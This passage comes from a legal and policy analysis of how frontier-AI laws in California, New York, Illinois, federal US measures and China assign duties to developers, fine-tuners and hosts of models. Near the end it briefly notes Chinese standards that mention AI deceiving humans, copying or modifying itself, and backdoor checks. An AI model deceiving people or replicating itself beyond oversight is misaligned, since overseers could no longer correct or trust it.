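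- The company adding 1.2 × 10^26 to a smaller model would have been a developer under the main threshold.

This history strengthens the own-compute reading of SB 53. When the legislature wanted to regulate fine-tuners in 2024, it named them and set a threshold based on the compute they added. That stricter bill exempted fine-tuners who used less than 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 is a narrower bill by the same author, so it would be surprising if it covered every fine-tuner of a frontier model through an indirect reference.

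SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies and other operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model and to assess whether those customers planned to train one. SB 53 has no equivalent duty, which is another sign that it places responsibility on the company training the model and not on its suppliers.

### Enforcement and the yearly review

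Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53's transparency rules. The penalty clause covers large frontier developers, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A smaller frontier developer still has to publish its reports and disclose incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so. The whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers of any size, and a court can award legal fees to an employee who wins a case.

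The public will get little information about individual incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report each year on disclosures by employees. Both reports will contain only anonymised, combined information, so a customer using a hosted model can't learn from them whether that model was involved in an incident.

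The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by the same date and every year after. It must consider international standards, comments from groups including the open-source community, whether people outside the company can verify who is covered, and whether a company can tell before it starts training that the act will apply. The own-compute reading does better on this last point, because a modifier can plan its own computing budget but may not know how much compute the original developer used.

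The department can only recommend changes, so any change needs a new law. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. According to the Assembly floor analysis, the review could cost an estimated hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations would still leave out all four Chinese models in the table, unless their later training used a very large amount of compute. It would cover a modifier that adds 3 × 10^25 operations of its own, which would close the gap in the second case. Because the department must review the definition of a frontier developer, it could also recommend that the law state whether an original developer's compute counts toward a modifier's total. The list of definitions it must review does not include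 "deploy" or "substantially modified".

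## Other American rules on hosted and derived models

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, so a company that only hosts a frontier model or lightly fine-tunes one probably isn't a developer in either state. The first version of New York's law would also have covered some distilled models and some buyers of models, but legislators removed both rules before the law took effect. Federal officials test Chinese models and keep DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems, but neither measure gives an American host a developer's duties.

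### New York's amended definition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in 2025 and then replaced its text with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

New York's amended act defines a frontier developer in almost the same words as California's SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the condition about the person's own computing power. The argument for counting only a modifier's own compute is therefore as strong in New York as in California. New York's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

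Unlike SB 53, New York's act has a location clause, which limits it to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A host that runs a Chinese developer's frontier model in Albany can therefore bring that model within the act, but the duties still belong to the developer.

The state may be unable to enforce those duties against developers without an American presence. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique written before the amendment, objects that the Attorney General has "no practical means" of compelling them to comply. The firm worries that American developers would bear the costs while their Chinese competitors ignored the law.

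### What happened to the distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the law, defined two kinds of frontier model. The first took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. The second was a smaller model distilled from one of the first kind, with similar or equivalent capabilities, using more than $5 million worth of computing.

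The $5 million figure would have applied to much smaller training runs. If an Nvidia H100 processor costs $2 an hour and runs at the speed the European Commission assumes, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the main threshold.

Most companies that distilled a model at this price would still have had no duties, because the duties applied only to "large developers". These were companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total training such models. A company could have distilled 16 models at $6 million each without reaching that total.

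The clause mattered mostly to laboratories that had already spent more than $100 million. If one of them distilled its largest model into a cheap one, it would have needed a safety protocol for the cheap model too. It also couldn't have released the cheap model if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

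The amended act has no distillation clause, so a distilled model is now a frontier model only if it passes 10^26 operations under the general rule. That rule counts the original training run and any later modifications to "a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a small model from random weights on a large model's outputs, there is no preceding model, so the large model's training compute shouldn't count.

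The result may differ if the company makes the small model by cutting parts out of the large one and retraining what remains. The large model is then the preceding model, and the computing power used to train it counts toward the total. A laboratory that did this to its own frontier model would still have a frontier model. An outside company usually wouldn't be covered, because it didn't itself use the computing power that trained the large model.

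Some summaries don't fully reflect the amendment. One in the National Law Review combines the new $500 million revenue threshold with the old distillation clause and the old $100 million cost condition, neither of which is in the amended text.

### Buying a model or buying its developer

The first version also moved a large developer's duties to a buyer that acquired full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, if the developer kept none of those rights. The buyer then became the large developer. An ordinary host would never have met this condition, because a developer that licenses a model keeps rights in it. If the seller had kept even a minor right, the duties would have stayed with the seller.

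The amended act drops this rule, so the duties depend on who trained the model. Suppose a startup trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it outright to a retailer. The startup remains a frontier developer but no longer has the model. The retailer can offer the model to the public without publishing a transparency report, because the retailer hasn't trained anything. If the startup then closes, nobody has a developer's duties for the model.

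If the retailer buys the startup instead, the startup keeps its duties. The act also adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, so if the retailer has more than $500 million in revenue, buying the startup would make it a large frontier developer. A buyer that wants to avoid these duties therefore has a reason to buy the model rather than the company.

### New York's penalty on "any person"

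The amended act still mentions changes of ownership in its rules on disclosure statements. The New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, the companion bill to S. 8828, sets out these rules. A large frontier developer must file a statement of its main owners and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes.

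Only large frontier developers have to file, and buying a model doesn't make a company one, even though the renewal rule could suggest that legislators expected a model's new owner to file.

The penalty for not filing should concern hosts more. It applies if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in New York without the disclosure the section requires. A company that runs a model for customers deploys and operates it. On a broad reading, a cloud company that served a foreign developer's frontier model could owe $1,000 a day until someone filed the disclosure, plus the developer's unpaid share of the office's costs.

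The narrower reading, under which only large frontier developers can owe the penalty, fits the section better. A host that isn't required to file hasn't failed to file. It also couldn't easily supply the required information, such as a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of a private Chinese company. The act never defines "large frontier model", which suggests careless drafting more than a plan to cover hosts.

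However, the broad reading would let the state get around Burgher Gray's objection, because the state could penalise a host within its reach when the developer was beyond it. The new office should use its rulemaking power to tell hosts which reading it will follow.

### Illinois and its audits

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

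SB 315 defines a frontier developer as a person who trains, or starts training, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. It omits California's wording about computing power the person "has used, or intends to use". The cumulative reading, in which the original developer's compute counts toward a modifier's total, is therefore slightly easier to support than in California.

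The cumulative reading would still make the phrase about computing power redundant, as it would in California. A company that only lightly fine-tunes a model is therefore probably not a developer in Illinois either, though the text is less clear than California's.

The Illinois act also has no distillation clause and no rule that makes a buyer the developer. It repeats New York's filing rules, including the penalty on "any person", but requires the developer to renew the statement every year.

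Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring audits. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the duty begins.

A modifier would need an audit only if it had more than $500 million in revenue together with its affiliates and had used more than 10^26 operations, which on the better reading must be its own. Hosting alone never triggers the duty. An auditor may still contact a host, because the act entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, and records showing who had access to a model's weights may be on the host's servers. The act doesn't expressly require the host to hand over these records, so a developer that relies on a cloud company should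 include that requirement in their contract.

Illinois also encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold. If Gemini makes Google a frontier developer, Google could report such an incident involving the copy of DeepSeek R1 it hosts, but it wouldn't have to. Chicago couldn't require such reports, because the act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

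These definitions will matter to more companies as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm reads each of the three states' laws as covering any developer whose models people in that state can use.

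### Federal tests of Chinese models

The federal government evaluates Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI's first report on DeepSeek stems from President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

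For that report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The table shows the main result of that evaluation and of three later ones.

| Chinese model | Main result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | American models solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks |
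| Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on such tasks, but ahead of earlier open-weight models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the most capable models |
| Kimi K3 | 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The American models in the first comparison were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI (2026) based its estimate for V4 Pro on benchmarks in several fields, which it ran in April. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) describes as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in June 2026. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Khanna (2026) cited a preliminary assessment of K3's cyber abilities by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

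The evaluations also cover censorship. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A customer running a Chinese-language service would therefore notice censorship that a host's American customers might never see.

None of this creates duties for hosts, so an evaluation doesn't oblige AWS to warn its customers, add safeguards or withdraw a model that did badly. It also doesn't change who counts as a developer under the state laws, because K3's skill at cyberattacks doesn't affect whether its training passed 10^26 operations. But New York and Illinois both leave other legal duties in place, so a customer who suffered harm could use a published evaluation in a negligence case to argue that the host should have known about a weakness.

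### Bans on government use

A Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. "Technology" could include DeepSeek's R1 model running on an American server, depending on how the order defines what it excludes. If the order names only DeepSeek's app and online service, an agency could argue that R1 on AWS is an Amazon service and so isn't excluded.

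The reasons for a ban apply only partly to hosted copies. An agency using R1 on AWS wouldn't be sending its data to DeepSeek. But training can build weak safeguards and censorship into the weights, and therefore into every copy, so an agency that wants to avoid those risks has good reason to exclude hosted copies too. Until a host knows whether a ban covers hosted copies, it would be wise to leave DeepSeek's models out of what it sells to civilian agencies.

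Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to go much further. After a seven-month investigation that began in April 2026, they recommended banning all Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

Congress would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. A ban covering contract work would affect integrators as well as hosts. A contractor whose programmers used GLM-5 through Kiro might have to stop, even though the model runs in Virginia. AWS could presumably still offer GLM-5 to its other customers.

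### Federal proposals that could reach hosts

The Trump administration has considered requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a late-2026 Reuters report in the Straits Times, gives an example of what the plan would cover: Airbnb's customer-service agent, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

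Disclosure would change little for a host such as AWS, which already lists its Chinese models by name. It would matter more to integrators. It would also matter more to modifiers if "use" included building on a Chinese model, as Cursor did when it based Composer 2 on a version of Kimi.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. It had not done so by the time of the Reuters report. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop an American host from paying it a share of revenue. Their effect on a host that downloads the weights and pays Moonshot nothing would depend on how the government wrote them.

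A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 comes closest to banning hosting itself. CoinGeek's *US bill proposes 20-year imprisonment for DeepSeek users* describes it as a ban on importing Chinese AI products, with prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations. If downloading weights from China counts as importing them, a host would violate the ban by adding a new Chinese model to its catalogue. The effect on copies the host already had is less clear. Congress hasn't enacted the bill, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

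In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, now in effect, to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by remotely renting advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to or for a company based in China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that amount at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

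The rule doesn't stop an American cloud company from serving R1 to its own customers, because DeepSeek gets no computing power. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers data-centre customers that "train or provide models for" Chinese companies. A firm in Singapore that ran Kimi K3 for Moonshot under contract might fit that description, but a firm that downloaded R1 and served it without any arrangement with DeepSeek probably wouldn't.

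### Whether federal law changes the state definitions

Congress has not replaced the states' definitions with its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because leading developers will operate in those states. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that the states may still move faster on technology policy (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

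New York and Illinois have both prepared for federal rules that developers could follow instead of state ones. New York's new office may accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. Illinois lets developers satisfy its whole act by following designated federal rules, provided those rules also require independent audits. In both states, a developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rules also breaks state law. Only companies that are already frontier developers can use these options, so a host gains no duties from them.

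## China's duties on whoever offers the service

China's Interim Measures apply to whoever offers a generative AI service to the mainland public, so a cloud host or app maker can have duties there that it wouldn't have for the same model in the EU or California. The work it must do before launch depends mostly on whether the authorities have already reviewed the model and whether the company has changed it.

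### Who counts as a provider

Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through programmable interfaces (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Under Article 2, these services generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Neither article requires the provider to have trained the model. By contrast, a provider under EU law must have developed the model or had it developed, and a frontier developer under California law must have trained it.

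One model can have several providers in China. DeepSeek is the provider of its own chatbot, a Chinese cloud company that sells API access to DeepSeek's R1 model can be the provider of that service, and a travel company that builds a chatbot on the API can be a provider too. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) says a company can become a provider by calling another company's model through an API or by wrapping an existing AI product in a new one.

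The definition covers only services for the public, so a company that gives a chatbot only to its own staff is normally outside the measures. It is less clear whether they cover a host that sells only to businesses. Han Kun thinks such a service may still count as public if the business customers use it to serve the public, for example in customer support. Even a test version may count if enough people use it.

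A repository that only stores weights probably isn't a provider, because the files generate nothing until someone runs them. A developer that publishes weights but offers no service in mainland China probably isn't one either. Developers can still have duties under China's 2023 rules on deep synthesis, which cover software that generates text, speech, images and similar content. Companies that supply the technology for such services must also file their algorithms if the services could sway public opinion, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

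The measures don't protect users outside mainland China. When AWS serves R1 to customers in Virginia, neither AWS nor DeepSeek is offering that service to the mainland public.

### Duties that assume control of the model

A provider is legally responsible, as the producer, for the content its service generates. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and spreading it, fix the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If inspectors ask, it must also explain where its training data came from and how it was labelled. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can suspend the service.

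The travel company could block an illegal answer, but it couldn't retrain a model it uses only through an API, or explain how DeepSeek labelled its data. The measures have no rule for dividing these duties among several providers of the same model. The travel company would have to get DeepSeek's help by contract, and it would still be responsible to the authorities for its own chatbot.

### Full filing and local registration

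Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to the Library of Congress (2023), the draft measures would have required providers in general to apply for a security assessment before offering a service.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, applies Article 17 through two procedures, a full filing and a lighter registration. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide for companies, describes the full filing as follows:

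1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and obtains a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, including a security assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the service itself and creates test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
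5. The CAC repeats the review and the technical evaluation, and issues a filing number if the service passes.

The guide treats the algorithm filing as a separate procedure with its own online form and self-assessment.

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to assess a service. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything about politics. The standard presents these tests as reference methods, and CSET doubts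 how enforceable its stricter provisions are.

Registration is for applications that directly call a model that has already been filed. The company submits many of the same documents and test accounts, but not the security assessment report. The Guangzhou guide describes a single route to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for both procedures. But the CAC's official notice of the latest filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is the better authority, and it leaves registration to local offices. It also requires applications already online to prominently display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

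The table shows how use of both procedures has grown. The October totals come from the official notice, and the earlier official figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Sabio's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications or functions registered locally |
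|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds. As ABC Color points out, neither column counts models or companies.

### Calling a filed Chinese model

Suppose the travel company's chatbot sends every question to a filed Chinese model through the developer's API and returns the answers unchanged. The company is a provider, but if its chatbot falls under Article 17, the chatbot should need only registration. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* reaches the same conclusion for apps, websites and connected devices. Adding a system prompt or a search tool shouldn't change this, because the company still calls the model that the authorities reviewed.

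The rules are less clear if the company downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own servers. The CAC's notice covers applications that call a filed model through an API "or other means" (或其他方式), which could include running an unmodified copy. But Sabio, who writes for AppInChina, a firm that helps companies with these procedures, says "independently deployed models" need a full filing.

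The notice's wording slightly favours registration, but Sabio's view has a good practical basis. A developer's filed service includes filters and blocked keywords that don't come with the weights. The authorities test accounts with and without those filters, so they evidently care about the difference. A company that wants to run its own copy should ask the provincial office before it launches.

Since 16 November 2026, Apple has also required every app in its mainland Chinese store to declare whether it offers AI-generated content (Sabio, 2026, *Apple Adds AI and Security Assessment Declarations for Apps in China*). Existing apps have until 31 January 2027. An app that uses another company's model must supply that company's filing details and an authorisation agreement. A company that downloaded R1 under the MIT licence has no individual agreement with DeepSeek to supply. Apple might accept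 the licence as authorisation, but the company would have to find out.

### Fine-tuning a filed open-weight model

Suppose the travel company fine-tunes a filed open-weight model on 50,000 customer conversations and offers the result to the public. It is still a provider, but it probably now needs a full filing of its own.

The official texts don't define how much fine-tuning triggers a new filing, and commercial guides disagree. Sabio includes fine-tuned models among those that need a full filing and sets no minimum amount of training. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* uses a test of whether the company developed or "significantly" modified the underlying model, so small changes might not require a filing.

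The CAC's wording fits Sabio's reading better. Registration is for applications that directly call a filed model's capabilities, and a company that has changed the weights is calling a different model. The original developer's filing doesn't obviously help the travel company either. Article 17 lets a provider modify its own filing, and the national standard calls for providers to reassess their services after important updates, but the travel company has no filing to modify. It could still argue that a trivial change leaves the filed model's capabilities intact, and a local office might agree.

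On the stricter reading, China requires a review even of modifications that use too little compute to reach the EU's one-third threshold. For example, if fine-tuning on 50,000 conversations weakened the model's refusals, the filing tests would measure that. But a small firm has to go through the full procedure even for a harmless change, which gives it a reason to rely on prompts instead of fine-tuning.

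The modifier would also struggle with the standard's tests of training data. For each type of data, such as text or images, assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The travel company can provide its own conversations but not the trillions of tokens the original developer used. The standard has no special rule for modifiers, so the authorities would have to accept a test of the new data alone or rely on the developer's earlier filing.

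### Hosting an American open-weight model

If a company in Shanghai downloads one of Meta's Llama models and sells access to the public, that company is the provider of the service. Meta doesn't become the provider by publishing the weights. The Shanghai company can't use registration unless someone has already filed the model.

A national standards committee's technical document from February 2024 seems to rule out the service. In AGORA's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), a provider that builds on a third party's foundation model must use one "that has been filed with the main oversight department". If nobody has filed Llama, the Shanghai company doesn't meet this requirement.

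The text requires a provider to use a filed model and doesn't mention filing one for someone else, so it gives little support to a company that plans to file the model itself. But failing the requirement didn't necessarily end an application. The 2024 document lets a company report that it doesn't conform to a provision and explain why, in which case the assessment concludes that the service partly meets the requirements. The authorities then decide whether that is enough.

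The 2025 national standard is based on the 2024 document but leaves out its clause on filed foundation models. This makes it easier to argue that a company may file a service built on a foreign model. The argument could still fail, because the standard's preface doesn't withdraw the earlier document and the CAC can refuse a filing. Article 7 of the Interim Measures also requires foundation models to have lawful sources, so the company would at least have to comply with Meta's licence.

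Apple has shown that a foreign company can complete a filing. On 8 July 2026, its Shanghai subsidiary completed one for Apple Intelligence on iPhones, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported that the CAC announced the filing a week later, along with those of six other services that run on phones. Shanghai's regulator added tablets and laptops in November.

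Apple's filing is weak evidence that the authorities would accept Llama. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Apple trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. The official records for Apple's Chinese iPhones also list two filed Alibaba models. Apple therefore had a model made for China, a local company responsible for it and a Chinese partner, while the Shanghai host would have only a copy of a model made for the rest of the world.

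These rules also apply to companies that serve Chinese users from abroad. If a foreign service breaks them, the CAC can have other bodies use technical measures against it under Article 20, which in practice means blocking it.

### A company within reach, but different tests

China's approach deals well with an absent developer, because the authorities could order the Shanghai host to correct or suspend its service even if Meta ignored the CAC. Neither the EU's AI Office nor California has a clear equivalent power over a company that only hosts a model. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, Chinese regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

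Passing the Chinese tests shows little about catastrophic risk. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The list includes promoting terrorism and endangering national security, so some dangerous answers would count as failures, but it has no separate item for helping someone make a biological weapon or for a model escaping human control.

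The 90% pass mark also suits content moderation better than catastrophic risk. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. A regulator might tolerate those answers for a while if they were false claims about history, but if even a few gave working instructions for a nerve agent, the pass rate would not be a useful measure of the model's safety.

The 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test for any of these dangers, and the 2025 standard drops the paragraph. The newer standard does require regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. These checks improve security but don't measure what a model could help an attacker do.

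Other recent rules also focus on services. Measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, and one such service was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October. A general AI law could change who is responsible, and according to Merits & Tree, China's main economic planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on one.
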